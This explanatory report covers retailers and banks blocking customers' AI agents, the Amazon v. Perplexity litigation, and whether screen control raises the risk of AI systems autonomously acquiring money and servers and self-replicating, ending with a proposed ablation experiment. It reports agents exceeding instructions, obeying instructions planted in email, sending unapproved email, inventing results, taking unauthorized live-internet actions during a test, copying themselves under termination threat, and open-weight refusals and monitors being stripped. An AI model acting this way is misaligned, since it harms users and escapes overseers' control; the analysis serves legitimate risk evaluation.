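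Amazon has also relied on cooperation, changing its robots.txt file to exclude two OpenAI bots, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises*.

Banks made similar decisions in October. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts on October 13 that letting in any outside agent was too risky for customers and the bank. A spokeswoman confirmed that JPMorgan doesn't let third parties log in with customers' credentials, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. Agents can still read some data, such as balances, through open-banking services like Plaid, which share account information with the customer's permission. Agents can't send money or pay bills this way, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts*.

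Other banks set similar limits. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that Citigroup allows only limited, read-only access through approved providers. Charles Schwab is building a connection that would let agents check balances and do research but not move money. Bank of America is restricting agents, and its chief executive wants a person involved whenever money leaves an account.

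It's hard to tell how well the banks enforce these rules. Schwab's chief executive said the bank blocks "tens and twenties" of attempts by major agents each week, but that counts only the agents Schwab recognized. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* reports that JPMorgan's finance chief said the bank blocks credential sharing and screen scraping where possible. People familiar with the matter told Axios that some agents inside customer accounts seemed to go beyond their instructions. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* notes that neither Axios nor Reuters confirmed that any customer had lost money.

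Since September 15, Cloudflare's default settings for new domains have allowed search crawlers but blocked AI training bots and user-directed agents on pages with ads. User-directed agents include those that operate a browser, according to PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages*. Site owners can change the setting, but some agents will get blocked because an owner never looked at it. The default works only on agents that Cloudflare recognizes, and in Fayolle and colleagues' tests before the change, most agents got past Cloudflare's free tools.

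Walmart and Zillow stopped agents by accident. Walmart's human-verification prompts interrupted Muse's shopping sessions even though Walmart is one of Meta's retail partners, and Walmart said it hadn't intended this. Zillow acknowledged that its anti-scraping defenses sometimes stop agents it permits. Delta said it has no integration that lets outside agents book flights on its site, but it didn't confirm whether it deliberately blocks any.

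Many online shops had barely restricted AI bots before these disputes. Maynard cites a July 2026 Akamai report that found commerce companies applied only monitoring to more than 90% of AI bot activity and allowed about three-quarters of the rest. If monitoring didn't stop any visits, at least 97% of this activity went through. These figures cover only bots that Akamai identified as AI, so they probably miss some silent agents.

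### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main court case concerns Comet, Perplexity's browser. Its assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives its next instructions. Amazon sued in November 2025, partly because Comet's user-agent string didn't reveal when the assistant was active. In March 2026, a district judge issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main federal law against hacking) and a similar California law.

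The Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction on August 4. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Circuit Judge Milan Smith (2026) explained that the federal law applies to someone who "accesses" a computer, meaning gains entry to it. Only the user's browser communicated with Amazon, while Perplexity's servers exchanged screenshots and instructions with the user's computer. The court concluded that the user had probably accessed Amazon with Perplexity's tool, and that Perplexity had not. Smith also warned that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for using the assistant.

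The ruling covers only one preliminary injunction and the facts then before the court, so it doesn't establish a general right to use agents. Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service. The reasoning also depends on where the browser runs. Muse's browser runs in Meta's cloud, so Meta's computers contact the store directly, and a court could decide that Meta does access Amazon.

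On September 10, the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin writes that Amazon was now relying on contract law instead of hacking law. Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026) reports that by December 1 the district judge had cut some of the amended claims but allowed those about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. That ruling did not decide whether Amazon was right.

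### Should a site admit a customer's agent?

The case for admitting these agents is that they act for a real customer, who chose the agent, owns the account and pays for the order, so a block mainly hurts that customer. Maynard expects blocked shoppers to go to a site that works. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that Perplexity frames the issue as users' right to choose their AI, and claims that Amazon objects because agents don't see its ads.

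The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union also urged the Ninth Circuit to reject Amazon's broad interpretation of the hacking laws. But someone can oppose using those laws against agents and still think a shop should be able to refuse agents.

Amazon argues that companies offering to buy things from other businesses should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. It compares agents to food delivery apps, which work with restaurants that agree to participate. Amazon says its own tool for buying from other brands' websites identifies itself and lets brands opt out, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*.

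Sites also have security reasons to refuse. Meta says Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them and asks for confirmation before sensitive actions. Hiding the password protects it from theft, but doesn't stop an agent from doing the wrong thing after it logs in. Instinct's privacy notice lists unintended payments and manipulation through hidden instructions among the risks. Maynard describes one early tester who planted instructions in an email and watched Instinct follow them, and another who found it had sent an email without approval. If something similar happened in a bank account, the customer and the bank might disagree about who should bear the loss.

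As of August, Amazon's security evidence against Comet was weak. The Ninth Circuit noted that only one of the risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and it wasn't Amazon's. Perplexity also said it had fixed any such problems.

Companies have both commercial and security reasons to block agents, and it is hard to separate the two. *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) reported in November that the two companies were negotiating Muse's return, with ads and search among the main issues. Amazon's advertising business brings in $68.6 billion, according to UA.News' *Amazon and Meta discuss Muse AI agent's access to online store*, and an agent could steer shoppers around the ads. Banks could lose cheap deposits if agents moved customers' savings to accounts that pay more interest. JPMorgan is testing its own tool for moving customers' money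 to earn more.

A site can allow agents to take some actions and block others, as Maynard recommends. Shopify's checkout tools already let compatible agents fill in the details and submit an order once the buyer confirms it. The buyer takes over for any required authentication. Read-only access to a bank account is a similar compromise, but it still carries some risk because an agent can act elsewhere on what it reads. An undeclared agent could still browse a shop's open catalog, but at checkout it would need a payment that the shop and the bank accept.

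## Does screen control add autonomy risk beyond shell and API access?

The agents that shops and banks block usually act for a customer, who can switch them off. Autonomy risk concerns an AI system that obtains money, accounts or computing power and keeps itself running without a human operator. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) contrasts such systems with today's agents, which depend on computing power and tools that a person provides.

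An AI system could do much of this through a shell or an API, without looking at a screen. A shell is a command line for running programs and managing files. An application programming interface (API) lets one program request a service from another, for example to rent a server without opening a web page. Screen control adds risk only if it lets an agent do things it couldn't do with a shell, APIs and a scripted browser.

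### What to compare

Marginal uplift is the difference between two probabilities:

Uplift = P(success with shell, APIs, scripted browser and screen control) − P(success with shell, APIs and scripted browser)

Success has to mean the same thing with and without screen control, for example that the system has rented a server with money it earned and is still running 30 days later. If it succeeds 20% of the time with screen control and 17% without, the uplift is 3 percentage points.

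The baseline for measuring what screen control adds has to include a model that can write its own browser scripts. When a renamed field breaks an old script, a model with a shell can read the error, inspect the DOM and write a new script. Suppose the old script succeeds on 20% of sites, a model that writes scripts on 55%, and the same model with screen control on 60%. Comparing the last with the old script would show a gain of 40 points, but 35 of those come from the model's ability to program.

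A model that accepts images can also build its own screen control by writing a script that saves a screenshot and clicks at chosen coordinates, as the harness does in Google's Playwright example. Leaving the screen-control tool out of a product therefore removes very little capability if the product still provides a shell, a browser and image input.

Uplift also depends on the other steps. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of earning money, a 40% chance of opening the accounts it needs, a 10% chance of passing identity and payment checks, and a 30% chance of keeping itself running, with each figure assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. Its chance of completing all four is:

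0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.6%

If screen control doubled the chance of opening the accounts, the total would rise from 0.6% to 1.2%. If the identity and payment checks disappeared, the same doubling would raise the total from 6% to 12%. Screen control could therefore add little risk now and more later, even if it didn't improve.

### The case for a small uplift

Bot operators already reached many websites with scripts and paid services, although the evidence is weaker for small services and long-lived accounts. But these human operators had money and suppliers, which an agent acting alone may lack.

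Companies sell computing power through APIs, so an agent with a cloud account can rent and manage servers from a shell. But an API key normally comes with an account, which customers usually open on a web page. The argument that APIs make screen control unnecessary is therefore convincing only for an agent that someone has already given an account.

An agent could also take over other people's computers instead of renting its own. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) considers AI worms, which would spread by finding weaknesses in systems they hadn't encountered before. Such a worm wouldn't have to fill in registration forms and would mainly run code, so screen control would add little.

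Identity and payment are the hardest barriers for an agent that tries to rent computers openly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives identity checks for cloud computing as an example of a step that current models can't reliably complete. Screen control doesn't supply a genuine identity document, which suggests that it adds only a little autonomy risk beyond shell and API access as long as providers enforce the checks. This argument would be weaker if a provider asked for no documents and accepted payments that don't go through a bank.

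### The case for a larger uplift

Some services have no API. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that screen control can reach old and proprietary software that nobody has connected to an agent, though it is less dependable because the effect of a click depends on window layout, timing and hidden state. But a model can already use the DOM to script many websites that have no API, so screen control mostly adds access to canvas interfaces and remote desktops.

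Suppose those interfaces make up 10% of the services an agent might use, and screen control raises its success on them from 10% to 60%. The average uplift across all services is then only 5 points. An agent that can choose among many cloud companies could avoid the difficult ones. If it needs one particular service and that service is among the 10%, the uplift is 50 points.

An agent working alone would also encounter many unfamiliar websites, with no developer to write or repair its scripts. This is a good reason to expect a model to do better than a fixed script, but it doesn't show that the model needs screenshots, because a model that reads the DOM can also repair a script.

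The last argument is that an agent acting alone may have no outside CAPTCHA solver. A vision model can attempt a picture puzzle itself, but that doesn't help where a website scores visitors without showing them a puzzle. For some puzzles, the agent would only need to view one image and could submit the answer with a script, so the gain would come more from vision than from pointer control.

The evidence supports a substantial increase in autonomy risk from screen control only for services that the agent can't avoid and can use only by sight. On ordinary websites, a model that can program already has other ways to operate the page.

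### Helping a person or acting alone

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* distinguishes between people deliberately deploying self-replicating agents and agents replicating on their own initiative. Screen control could help in both cases, though in different ways.

A human operator can supply a passport, a bank card and existing accounts, and can complete any page the agent can't handle. If an operator needs accounts at 100 services and each takes 15 minutes to register, an agent that registers them all saves 25 hours. The operator could have registered them by hand, so the agent mainly saves time and has a much smaller effect on the chance of success.

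If an agent is acting alone, a page it can't operate may end the attempt, so screen control could matter more there. But the agent also has no legal identity and may have no money, so its overall chance of success can stay close to zero even if it becomes excellent at operating websites.

A test in which researchers give the agent accounts and money is closer to the first case. It can show what the agent does with those resources, but not whether it could have obtained them itself.

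### What the autonomy tests measured

In 2023, the research organization METR tested whether agents could complete tasks related to autonomous replication and adaptation. Its paper, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), defines this as the ability to earn money, use it to obtain more computing power, install and improve the system on new machines, and change strategy after a failure. The definition doesn't require a model to steal its own weights (its learned parameters), because the researchers also wanted to cover models whose weights had leaked.

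Four agents built from early versions of GPT-4 and Claude each attempted the same 12 tasks. Some tasks were simple, such as finding a password in a file, and others were much harder, such as setting up another language model on a rented server. The agents had no screen control. One had only a shell, while the other three could also run Python, search the web and use a browser that turned pages into text.

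The agents fully completed 9 of the 48 runs, all on the four easiest tasks. The shell-only agent completed two tasks, while an agent using the same version of GPT-4 with the browser and other tools completed four. The two additional tasks involved reading websites. This suggests that web access helped, but the second agent could also delegate work to copies of itself, and the researchers had developed its browser on one of these additional tasks.

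Kinniment and colleagues reported that their agents often failed to open accounts with services such as email providers, so they supplied credentials for most tasks. In one run, an agent gave up on registering with a web host after meeting a security check, then got stuck clicking the wrong element on another host's site. In another, a person ended a browsing session that had reached a CAPTCHA. Better screen control might have helped at these points, but agents also invented results, lost credentials and tried to shut down their own software. The models tested are now very old, so the test is useful mainly for its design.

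RepliBench, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, divides replication into smaller tests, which cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto that computing power and keeping it running. Some tests involve simplified identity checks or buying from a cloud provider. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time on the same 11.

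A system that needed four successes in a row, each with a 60% chance, would complete the sequence about 13% of the time, so a 60% average doesn't mean a 60% chance of replicating. Real services are also harder than the simplified versions, and the UK AI Security Institute considered the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

In these tests, the models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves and maintaining access. Screen control would probably help most with the first two, since they can involve registering and paying on websites. Copying software and keeping it running is mostly server administration, which agents do through a shell, so better screen control would have done little to improve the weakest stages. However, the tests simplify identity checks, and real ones could make money and computing power the harder things to obtain.

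The Institute's published results compare models and stages, not the same model with and without screen control, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from any one interface.

Other studies give the agent resources from the start. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) put agents in charge of services on a managed group of servers, with access to files, manuals and logs. The researchers gave them ordinary goals, such as balancing the workload, and recorded whether they copied themselves. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) added an automated process that periodically removed running services, to see whether agents would copy themselves when threatened with termination. Neither study tests whether an agent could open the account needed to rent servers.

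Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative". Of the two studies they assessed, the RepliBench paper gave evidence against the capability, and *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) gave evidence for it. Neither showed an agent obtaining resources, avoiding detection and continuing to replicate without help. The rating reflects this conflicting evidence, not an estimate that replication is unlikely. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

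### What happens when researchers change the interface

Several studies have compared screen control with code on ordinary computer tasks. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 440 matched tasks with the same starting conditions and automatic checks. One group worked only from the screen, and the other used a prepared set of commands for each application. The best screen agent completed 59.1% of the tasks and the best command-line agent 48.2%. The gap was much wider on web tasks, 88.2% against 35.3%, but the percentages imply there were only 17 of them.

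This result may overstate the uplift from screen control, because the command-line agents couldn't write their own programs to complete the tasks. After the researchers repaired missing commands, the command-line success rate rose by 21 points to 69.3%. That increase is almost twice the original gap between the two interfaces. The researchers used information from the automatic checks to make the repairs, so an agent working alone might not achieve the same score. Even so, an evaluator who gave the baseline poor tools could easily mistake their weaknesses for an advantage of screen control.

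*OpenComputer* let its command-line agent use a shell and Python as well as prepared commands. On 343 shared tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.0% from the screen and 67.2% from the command line, a much smaller gap for the same model. It took 141 seconds per task from the command line, compared with 622 from the screen.

The choice of tasks can reverse the result. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), agents with only a shell beat every screen agent on 45 phone tasks, which the researchers chose because they suited the command line. *PPT-Eval* (2026) also found that screen agents did much worse than a strong coding agent on PowerPoint tasks.

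A model can perform about as well through a screen as through an API when both offer the same operations. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, gave the same model either a screen or an API for four kinds of task, including navigating a simulated building. The scores were within four points of each other, and the model did better with the screen on two of the four. If this holds more generally, screen control adds most where it reaches operations that no API offers.

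None of these studies subtracts screen control from an agent that otherwise has everything:

| Test | What the agents could use | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks | Shell, and for three agents a text browser | The model and the other tools |
| RepliBench trend results | Not reported by interface | The model and the stage tested |
| *GUI vs. CLI* | Screen or prepared commands | Replaced one interface with the other |
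| *OpenComputer* | Screen, or shell and Python | Replaced one interface with the other |
| *OS-Helix* | Screen, with or without code | Removed code |
| *CUA-Universe* | Screen, with or without a command line | Removed the command line |

*OS-Helix* (2026) and *CUA-Universe* (2026) come closest to measuring what screen control adds to code. In *OS-Helix*, an agent completed 52.1% of tasks with code disabled and 62.8% with it enabled. *CUA-Universe* ran agents on the same 244 tasks with the screen alone and with the screen plus a command line. Both designs measure what code adds to screen control, but neither tests an agent with code alone, so the uplift from adding screen control is unknown. In *OS-Helix*, for example, an agent with code alone might complete 30% of the tasks or 60%, which would put that uplift at about 33 percentage points or about 3.

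### The unauthorized actions of 2026

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that agents had taken unauthorized action against real people and organizations during a cybersecurity test. The institute had run the test 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 such actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cybersecurity safeguards disabled, took the other two. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

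These counts don't distinguish between actions taken through a shell, an API or a screen. Security tests often give agents a shell, but that doesn't show how these agents carried out the 19 actions. The incident shows that agents can exceed the limits of a task without permission, but not that screen control made this possible.

Unauthorized action is also broader than autonomy risk as defined here. An agent can harm someone during a test without earning money, renting a server or continuing to run after the test ends.

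### What open weights change

The company behind a hosted model can monitor how people use it, refuse requests and close accounts. Whoever runs an open-weight model controls those safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute found that basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, and that the user can switch off separate monitoring systems. The developer can't fix a weakness in copies people have already downloaded.

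A system built on an open-weight model also wouldn't have to steal its weights to replicate, though it would still need hardware that can run them. For an agent acting alone, not having to steal the weights could matter more than better screen control.

Removing an agent's refusals raises its chance of success both with and without screen control, so it doesn't necessarily increase the uplift from screen control. The uplift would increase if the agent had mainly refused on-screen actions. For example, Claude for Chrome refused to solve a CAPTCHA that the same model solved in OpenClaw.

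A model's abilities can also improve after release. Aggarwal and Welleck note that two years ago agents often needed a separate model to find the right place to click, whereas a single model can now write the coordinates itself. Developers achieved this through practice environments, faster interaction and more training on locating objects. Someone with the weights could apply later methods to an older model, pair it with a better one for clicking, or put it in a new harness. A test that finds little uplift on release day may therefore need repeating months later, although nobody can withdraw the released weights if the result changes.

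The Institute cited external estimates from 2025 that put open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If the gap stays that short, a result from a closed model indicates what open-weight models will soon be able to do.

### An experiment that would measure the uplift

An evaluator could measure the uplift with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system and keeps the rest. The same model would attempt the same tasks under three conditions:

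1. It has a shell, APIs and a scripted browser. It can read the DOM and write or repair scripts, but it receives no images of the page.
2. It also receives screenshots, but still has to act through scripts that refer to page elements.
3. It can also click and type at screen positions.

The marginal uplift is the difference between the third condition and the first. Comparing both with the second shows how much of that uplift comes from seeing the page and how much from pointing at it. In the first condition, the evaluator would have to stop the model from sending screenshots to another vision model. It is less clear whether to allow ordinary text-recognition software, but allowing it would make the baseline stronger, since scripts can use it too.

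The script-writing and screen-control systems would use the same browser, profile, network address and method of delivering input. Developers would also need to put similar effort into each system, because weak tools distorted the first comparison in *GUI vs. CLI*.

The tests should run on copies of services in an isolated network, with simulated money, documents and servers. Some services would have APIs, some would have only ordinary web pages, and a few would draw their controls on a canvas. The evaluator would change some pages during a run, with nobody available to repair a script. The agent would have a simulated identity and bank account in half of the runs and face the checks without them in the other half. Comparing the two halves would distinguish how much the agent helps a human operator from what it can do alone.

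Since every condition uses the same tasks, the evaluator can count the ones on which the results differ:

Uplift = (b − c) / N

Here N is the number of tasks, b is the number the agent completes only with screen control, and c is the number it completes only without it. If N = 200, b = 30 and c = 10, the uplift is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 16 points if the tasks are independent.

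The full sequence from earning money to staying online is a harder test, because an agent may never complete it under any condition. Zero successes in 50 runs would still be consistent with a true success rate of almost 6%, so zero successes both with and without screen control wouldn't establish that screen control adds nothing. The evaluator would also need to start some runs partway through, for example with an account already open, and report how much screen control helps at each stage.
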